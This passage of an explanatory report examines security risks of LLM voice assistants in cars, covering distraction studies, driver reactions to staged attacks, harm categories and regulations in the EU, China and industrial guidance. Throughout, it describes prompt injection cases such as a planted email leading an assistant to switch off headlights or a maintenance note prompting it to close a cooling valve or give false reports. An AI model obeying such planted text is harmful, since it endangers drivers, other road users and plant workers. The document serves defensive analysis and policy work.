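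The researchers rated mental workload on a scale where 1 was driving with no other task and 5 was driving while solving sums and memorising words. The voice systems averaged 3.34, ranging from 2.37 in the best car to 4.57 in the worst. Five days of practice helped, but the systems that were difficult on the first day remained relatively difficult.

The drivers' reactions also stayed slower for up to 27 seconds after they finished using the voice system. A car at 110 km/h travels more than 800 metres in that time. Most of the effect wore off sooner, however. Strayer and colleagues estimated that the workload fell to level 3 after about 9 seconds and to level 2 after about 15.

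Stappen and colleagues write that these effects significantly increase the risk of a crash. The 2015 study measured how quickly and reliably drivers noticed a light, but did not measure crashes.

The systems of 2015 also made many mistakes and often required exact phrases, and LLMs should do better on both counts. Earlier experiments by the same group suggest how much that might help. Apple's Siri, which was error-prone at the time, scored above 4 for workload. A simulated system that never misheard the driver, because a researcher secretly typed in the words, still scored 3. Better understanding therefore removes some of the workload, but much of it comes from composing what to say.

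A newer study, *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), tested an LLM on public roads. In the study, 32 drivers in Maryland used Gemini Live through Android Auto. They wore a device that vibrated against the collarbone every few seconds, and they pressed a switch when they felt it.

| Task while driving | Vibrations missed |
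|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 29% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% |
| Gemini Live, one question and answer | 45% |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43% |
| Solving sums and memorising words | 52% |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call, and longer conversations did not become more demanding as they went on. Drivers' glances at the screen averaged well under a second, compared with the two-second limit in American guidelines.

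Monk and colleagues conclude that such assistants can be used safely, partly because several large studies of everyday driving found no higher crash risk during hands-free calls. However, in *Distracted driving*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, describes the evidence on talking on a mobile phone as mixed, whereas studies consistently link handling a phone to more crashes.

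Google commissioned the Gemini study from the consulting firm Exponent, and two of the five authors work for Google. The route also avoided highways. The main limitation for security is that the study only tested Gemini when it was working normally. The drivers could choose the subject and end the conversation by saying "stop", and an attacker might not allow either.

An attacker would probably distract a driver more by asking questions than by playing a long announcement. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes laboratory experiments in which talking slowed people's eye movements but listening did not. Strayer and colleagues had also found that listening to messages was less demanding than answering them.

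### How drivers react to false alarms

Experiments with staged attacks suggest that most drivers would not panic. *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 young drivers in a simulator. On one drive, a siren sounded when there was no emergency vehicle, and on another, false warnings lit up on the dashboard. Many drivers checked their mirrors at the siren and some pulled over, but nobody slammed on the brakes on either drive. A few did on a third drive, when the car began changing lanes by itself.

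*Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* describes a road test of 50 drivers in which researchers attacked the instrument cluster of a medium-sized lorry. Drivers who had no warning took 30 seconds on average to react, compared with 7.5 seconds for those who had been told about the threat and given simple instructions.

*Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) gives more detail on the same experiment. Of the ordinary drivers who received no warning, 9% stopped, compared with 83% of the professionals. Everyone who had the instructions stopped.

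Given these results, a fatal reaction to a false alarm seems to be the worst case rather than the usual one. Slow reactions are less reassuring if the attacker has turned off the headlights, because the driver needs to act quickly. Neither experiment included a spoken order to stop from an assistant the driver had come to trust, so the effect of such an order is unknown. Even if a carmaker judged the false alarm severe instead of critical, the alarm would still rate Very High, one level above the same email at a desk.

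### Who else can be harmed

Nassi and colleagues rate only the harm to the assistant's user. A car can also injure people who have never used the assistant, so Stappen and colleagues include four groups of possible victims in AgentHeLLM:

- the driver and passengers
- people and organisations that the assistant can reach in the driver's name, such as relatives and colleagues
- other road users and the surrounding infrastructure
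- the carmaker and the companies that provide its services

The paper lists seven values that an attack could harm for the people in the car. The list draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and is ordered by how serious the harm would be in a car.

| Value | Example of harm |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | Constant questions overload a driver on the highway |
| Mental and emotional well-being | A false warning of engine failure frightens the driver |
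| Privacy and personal data | The assistant sends the car's location to a stranger |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Planted information leads to biased recommendations |
| Material and economic resources | The heating runs at full power and drains the battery |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant mentions a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks a relative for money in the driver's name |

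One attack can belong in several rows. The false engine warning harms the driver's well-being, but if the driver stops in a fast lane, it also threatens lives, including those of people in the cars behind. An engineer who considered only the first effect would rate the attack too low.

The list helps engineers notice harms before they rate them, but it can't replace the rating because it contains no scores. For example, engineers who consider only the car's owner can easily overlook the danger that the headlight command poses to an oncoming motorcyclist.

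### Has anyone been hurt?

No publicly reported attack on an in-car LLM appears to have injured anyone. The Lynk & Co crash involved no attacker, and the attacks on Gemini were demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts.

Sceptics also doubt that many attackers want to cause crashes. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You*, from July 2026, argues that taking over a moving car is hard and that data theft and the shutdown of whole fleets are more realistic threats. Norwegian investigators found that the maker of some Chinese-built electric buses could still access them remotely, and worried that someone might switch the buses off rather than steer them. An expert named Wooderson told Auto Express that most criminals want money and gain little from a crash, although hostile governments and terrorists might have other motives.

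Reported incidents mostly support this view. The security company Upstream analysed 494 publicly reported incidents from 2025 across the car industry, according to Used Car News' *AI Opens Automotive Tech to Cyber Attacks*. WardsAuto reports that 68% of them involved data or privacy breaches. Thieves also attack the cars themselves. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) describes thieves who connected to a car's CAN bus through a headlight and reached the system that starts the engine.

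Other attacks have left drivers stranded. In mid-2025, extortionists used a companion app to take over ignition and door locks, then demanded money from the owners they had locked out. VicOne (2026) reports that an attack on an in-car breathalyser company prevented its customers from starting their cars.

The sceptics are probably right that most attackers will continue to seek money and data. But LLM assistants that can both read messages from strangers and operate a car are new. Tesla's Grok, for example, gained access to drivers' inboxes only in September 2026. A clean record over such a short period is weak evidence about the future. Attacks on cars can also clearly be dangerous. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU countries' cybersecurity authorities, notes that researchers and real incidents have shown that hackers can take full control of vehicles remotely.

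The argument about motive is also weaker when anyone can carry out the attack. A team of experts that spends a year getting through a gateway usually wants something in return, but someone who sends a planted email may just be a former friend with a grudge.

An attacker who wants money can also hurt someone unintentionally. A robber might use a false tyre warning to make a driver pull over on a quiet road, and the driver might swerve. Even an advertisement planted in a message could distract a driver at a busy junction.

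Such an injury might never be recorded as an attack. A crash caused by a planted email would look like any other distracted-driving crash unless investigators examined what the assistant said and which messages it had read. IIHS says there are no reliable estimates of how many crashes even ordinary driver distraction causes.

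## What regulators require of vehicles and industrial plants

UN Regulation 155 requires authorities to check how carmakers find and treat cyber risks. Carmakers rate the threats themselves, so they can rate one too low or overlook it. China's draft revision of the standard GB 4094 would require physical controls for certain functions. Security agencies from seven countries have published advice on connecting AI to machinery in factories and power plants.

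These rules differ most in how they deal with an assistant that misuses a permitted function. Suppose a driver on an unlit road asks for new messages, and text planted in one of them leads the assistant to switch off the headlights. Nobody has broken into the car, and the carmaker deliberately let the assistant operate the lights. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to consider such an attack but leaves the remedy largely to the company. The Chinese standard would miss it. The advice for industrial plants would prevent the equivalent attack on a plant, because the assistant would have no connection for sending the command. But that advice is voluntary and isn't addressed to carmakers.

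### A certified process for managing risk

In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out two stages of approval. In the first, an authority examines the company's processes for finding, rating and treating cyber risks, from a car's development until the last vehicle of its type is no longer in use. If the processes are good enough, the authority gives the company a certificate valid for up to three years.

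The carmaker then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, for which it can use TARA, then add proportionate protections and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections on a vehicle, alone or with the carmaker. It focuses on the risks that the assessment rated high, so it is less likely to test for a threat that the carmaker underrated.

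After the sale, the carmaker must keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer meets the requirements.

### What the list of threats covers

An annex lists 30 numbered threats in seven groups, and the carmaker has to consider all of them.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Servers that communicate with vehicles | An employee misuses access to a server to attack cars |
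| Communication channels | The car accepts information from an untrusted source |
| Software updates | An attacker fabricates an update |
| Unintended human actions | An attacker tricks the owner into loading malware |
| External connections | A poorly secured entertainment app gives access to vehicle systems |
| Data and code in the vehicle | Someone falsifies the settings of the brakes or airbags |
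| Weaknesses in design or protection | An unprotected gateway lets an intruder cross between networks |

The list does not mention AI, but several of its entries match attacks that researchers have carried out. These entries include unnecessary internet ports left open, like the one in the Jeep, and malicious diagnostic messages, like those that turned the Leaf's steering wheel.

The entry closest to a planted message covers accepting information from an untrusted source. The listed remedy is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. This stops someone from impersonating the carmaker's server, but an authentic email from a stranger can still contain instructions for the assistant.

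The remedy in the entry about tricking an innocent person is to give each user only the privileges they need. If a carmaker applied the same principle to the assistant, it might decide that the assistant doesn't need to be able to switch off the headlights. But the text concerns the roles of users, so a carmaker could comply without limiting the assistant's tools.

The regulation also requires carmakers to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those it lists, and to find a remedy that works if a listed one is insufficient. Prompt injection is now so well known that an assessment of an LLM assistant could hardly be exhaustive without it. An authority could refuse approval if the carmaker had identified the headlight attack and done nothing about it. If the carmaker had left the attack out of its assessment, whether the authority noticed would depend on the expertise of its staff.

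The regulation covers attacks but not accidents, so the Lynk & Co crash would fall outside it. An assessment of deliberate attacks might still have revealed the same weakness.

Regulation 155 could also help investigators after a crash, because it requires vehicles to be able to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. If that data included the messages the assistant had read and the tool calls it had made, investigators could tell a planted command from ordinary distraction. The regulation does not specify what to record at this level of detail, so a carmaker might record network traffic but not the assistant's context.

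### An LLM in a supplier's data centre

Regulation 155 covers an LLM in another company's data centre only indirectly. The carmaker must manage risks from suppliers and service providers, and its assessment must include the car's interactions with external systems, such as an LLM that sends tool calls to the car. Because these duties fall on the carmaker, the authority certifies BMW's processes, not Amazon's.

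The threats listed for servers, such as break-ins, dishonest staff, outages and data leaks, fit an LLM poorly. Third-party cloud providers are mentioned only as places where a carmaker might lose data. In the headlight example, the harmful command comes from text that the LLM was supposed to read, while the supplier's server is running normally and nobody has gained unauthorised access to it.

A carmaker must notify the authority of any change to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity. If an update lets the assistant read the driver's inbox, as Tesla's did for Grok, there is a good case for notifying the authority, because the car has a new source of outside text. It is less clear whether the carmaker should do so when a supplier replaces the model in its data centre and nothing in the car changes, though the new model may be easier to manipulate. The carmaker must at least keep its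 risk assessment up to date, so it needs the supplier to tell it about the change.

The amendments adopted so far don't change any of this. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists three up to 2025. One clarified the transition periods and another improved the examples of forged messages. The text that includes all three still doesn't mention AI, and there is no clear evidence of a pending amendment that would add it.

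### The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars to other rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of products that need approval from an outside body. Cars need such approval, but the Act puts them in a separate group of products that already have their own detailed safety laws.

Almost none of the EU AI Act's duties apply directly to a high-risk AI system in a type-approved car. Instead, when the European Commission adopts new rules under the vehicle laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for such systems, including accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Until then, the Act by itself does not require a carmaker to protect a car's headlights from a manipulated AI assistant.

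The Act's exception for vehicles can leave a more dangerous assistant with fewer direct duties under the Act than a safer one. An assistant that only plays music is probably not high-risk, but the Act still requires that people know they are talking to an AI. An assistant that can switch off the headlights might count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people. It would then be high-risk, and the exception would apply. The supplier of the underlying LLM has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but these do not determine which commands a car may accept.

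### China's list of physical controls

GB 4094 is China's mandatory standard for the symbols on a car's controls and warning lights. The industry ministry published a draft revision on 12 February 2026, 13 days before the Lynk & Co crash. The ministry was concerned about touchscreens and, according to a 15 February report by Internet Info Agency (2026), wanted drivers to be able to operate important functions without looking.

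The draft lists 19 functions that need a physical control. 中华网's *多家车企将回归实体按键 安全底线纠偏* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, names these:

- turn signals
- hazard lights
- horn
- gear selection
- windscreen wipers
- defrosting and demisting
- windows
- emergency call
- power cut-off in electric cars
- activation of driver assistance

Each control must have an operating area of at least 10 by 10 millimetres and give feedback that the driver can feel or hear.

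Turn signals and hazard lights are therefore on the list, but there is little evidence that headlights are. CHIP Online's *Çin'den otomobiller için yeni kural* (2026), a Turkish report, includes the high beam, but the Chinese reports do not. The confusion probably comes from a separate change to the draft's section on symbols. IGARR's *China* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary by a research institute in Brussels, lists changes to the high-beam marking in that section and the new requirements for physical controls in a different part of the standard.

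### When the Chinese standard would start

Press reports give different dates for the standard. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* wrongly gives 1 July 2026, when the standard was still a draft. China had notified the World Trade Organization of the draft in March, with comments due by 15 May, according to a list by the Czech standards office ÚNMZ (2026).

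The most detailed account of the ministry's February proposal is *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. It gives a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, with later dates for physical controls. New vehicle types would need them from the 13th month (January 2028), and already approved types would have until the 19th month (July 2028).

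Reports from August 2026 instead give July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) adds that the standard would then apply to all newly manufactured vehicles. The ministry may have moved the date, or journalists may have confused this standard with one for automated driving, which SESEC's summary shows was published in the same consultation with a proposed start of 1 July 2027. If the general start moved to July 2027 and the 12-month delay remained, new types would not need the physical controls until July 2028.

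The revision of GB 4094 now looks unlikely to take effect on the original date. *明年1月1日起，多项汽车新国标要强制执行了* (董, 2026), published on 9 December, reviews the vehicle rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, and GB 4094 is not among them. The revision still appears to be a draft with no final date, and the latest date reported is July 2027.

### What a physical switch can and cannot do

Even when in force, the standard would not stop the planted message from switching off the headlights. Carmakers would have to fit a physical control, but they could still let software operate the same function. The columnist 川雨玩车 (2026) explains in *实体按键回来了？* that drivers could keep using the screen as long as there was also a button. An assistant could therefore still open the windows or stop the wipers, both of which are on the list.

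The switch would help the driver undo the damage, provided it works independently of the assistant and the infotainment system.

China has required such independence for car doors, which from 1 January 2027 must have a mechanical release that works when the car loses power or its electronics fail, according to 董. A manipulated assistant could lock the doors of such a car, but it couldn't trap anyone inside. The published descriptions of the GB 4094 draft mention the size and feel of the controls but no requirement that they work when the electronics fail.

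In a separate draft from October, four Chinese ministries proposed that carmakers using touch controls for lights, wipers or defrosting must also provide physical ones, according to 金融界's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品* (2026). Carmakers would also have to assess how reliable and safe the touch controls are in different driving situations. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) reports that the draft includes testing requirements for new kinds of interaction between people and cars, which might extend to voice assistants. The requirements would apply to new models from 1 January 2027, but the ministries had not issued the final version by 6 December.

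This draft, which came after the crash, would give drivers a reliable way to turn the headlights back on. Like the GB 4094 revision, it would not forbid an assistant from turning them off.

China's new standard for driver assistance, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to such a ban. It divides systems into three classes. In the middle class, which can change lanes but does not follow a navigation route, 董 writes that the car may change lanes only when the driver moves a lever. An assistant that followed a planted instruction therefore could not make the car change lanes. This works like Lynk & Co's rule for headlights, except that the regulator has imposed it on every manufacturer.

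### Keeping LLMs away from the controls of a plant

Factories and power plants run on operational technology, which consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial controllers, fire control systems and the locks on a building's doors. Much of this technology is cyber-physical, like a car, and a wrong command can injure people.

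*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart, in collaboration with other US agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies list prompt injection among the risks and warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

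The regulators do not object to LLMs in parts of the company away from the machinery. LLMs typically run on the business networks, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. The models used near the machinery are typically simpler predictive ones, which can, for example, detect early signs of a fault.

#### One-way data flow

The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, and that the AI system have no permanent connection into the plant. When data goes on to business networks, they recommend one-way transfers.

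Suppose an engineer asks an LLM assistant to summarise maintenance notes, and one of them contains a planted instruction to close a cooling valve. The assistant may follow the instruction and produce a tool call, but no connection can carry that call to the valve. This protection works even if the model is fooled and nobody anticipated that command.

The assistant could still mislead the engineer by falsely reporting that the valve was stuck open, and the engineer might then close it by hand. The agencies recognise that false information and false alarms can cause operators to make mistakes, and recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature readings. An engineer in a control room usually has more time to check than a driver who hears a false tyre warning on a motorway.

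#### Human oversight

When AI systems control equipment, the agencies advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For example, a company could require an engineer to approve any change the AI system proposes beyond a set threshold.

In the headlight example, the driver would have to approve the command, so the attack would fail unless the driver did so without thinking. The advice to "limit" such control also leaves companies free to decide that some actions need no approval, and an assistant could then misuse its permission to act alone.

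The agencies also want logs to identify the AI system separately from any human user. Such logs would be useful in a car too.

#### Fallback

Companies should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system fails. They should also set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum accuracy for the system's output. Staff have to keep practising manual control, since people who rely on AI for years may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

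Fallback limits the harm from a bad command but doesn't necessarily prevent it. A threshold can detect a model that has begun to make many errors, but a single well-formed command to close a valve or turn off the headlights may look normal. In such cases, the physical switch in the Chinese draft serves the same purpose as manual control in a plant.

#### Could carmakers follow the same advice?

The guidance is not legally binding, so a plant owner can ignore it. A carmaker could adopt it, but strict one-way data flow would remove much of what drivers want from an assistant. For example, the assistant could read the tyre pressure aloud but could not turn on a seat heater. A carmaker could more easily apply the one-way rule to individual functions, so that the assistant receives information from the brakes and steering but cannot send them anything.

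Drivers would lose much less under the advice against letting LLMs make safety decisions. An assistant could still request a change to the headlights, as long as an enforcement layer decided whether to allow it.
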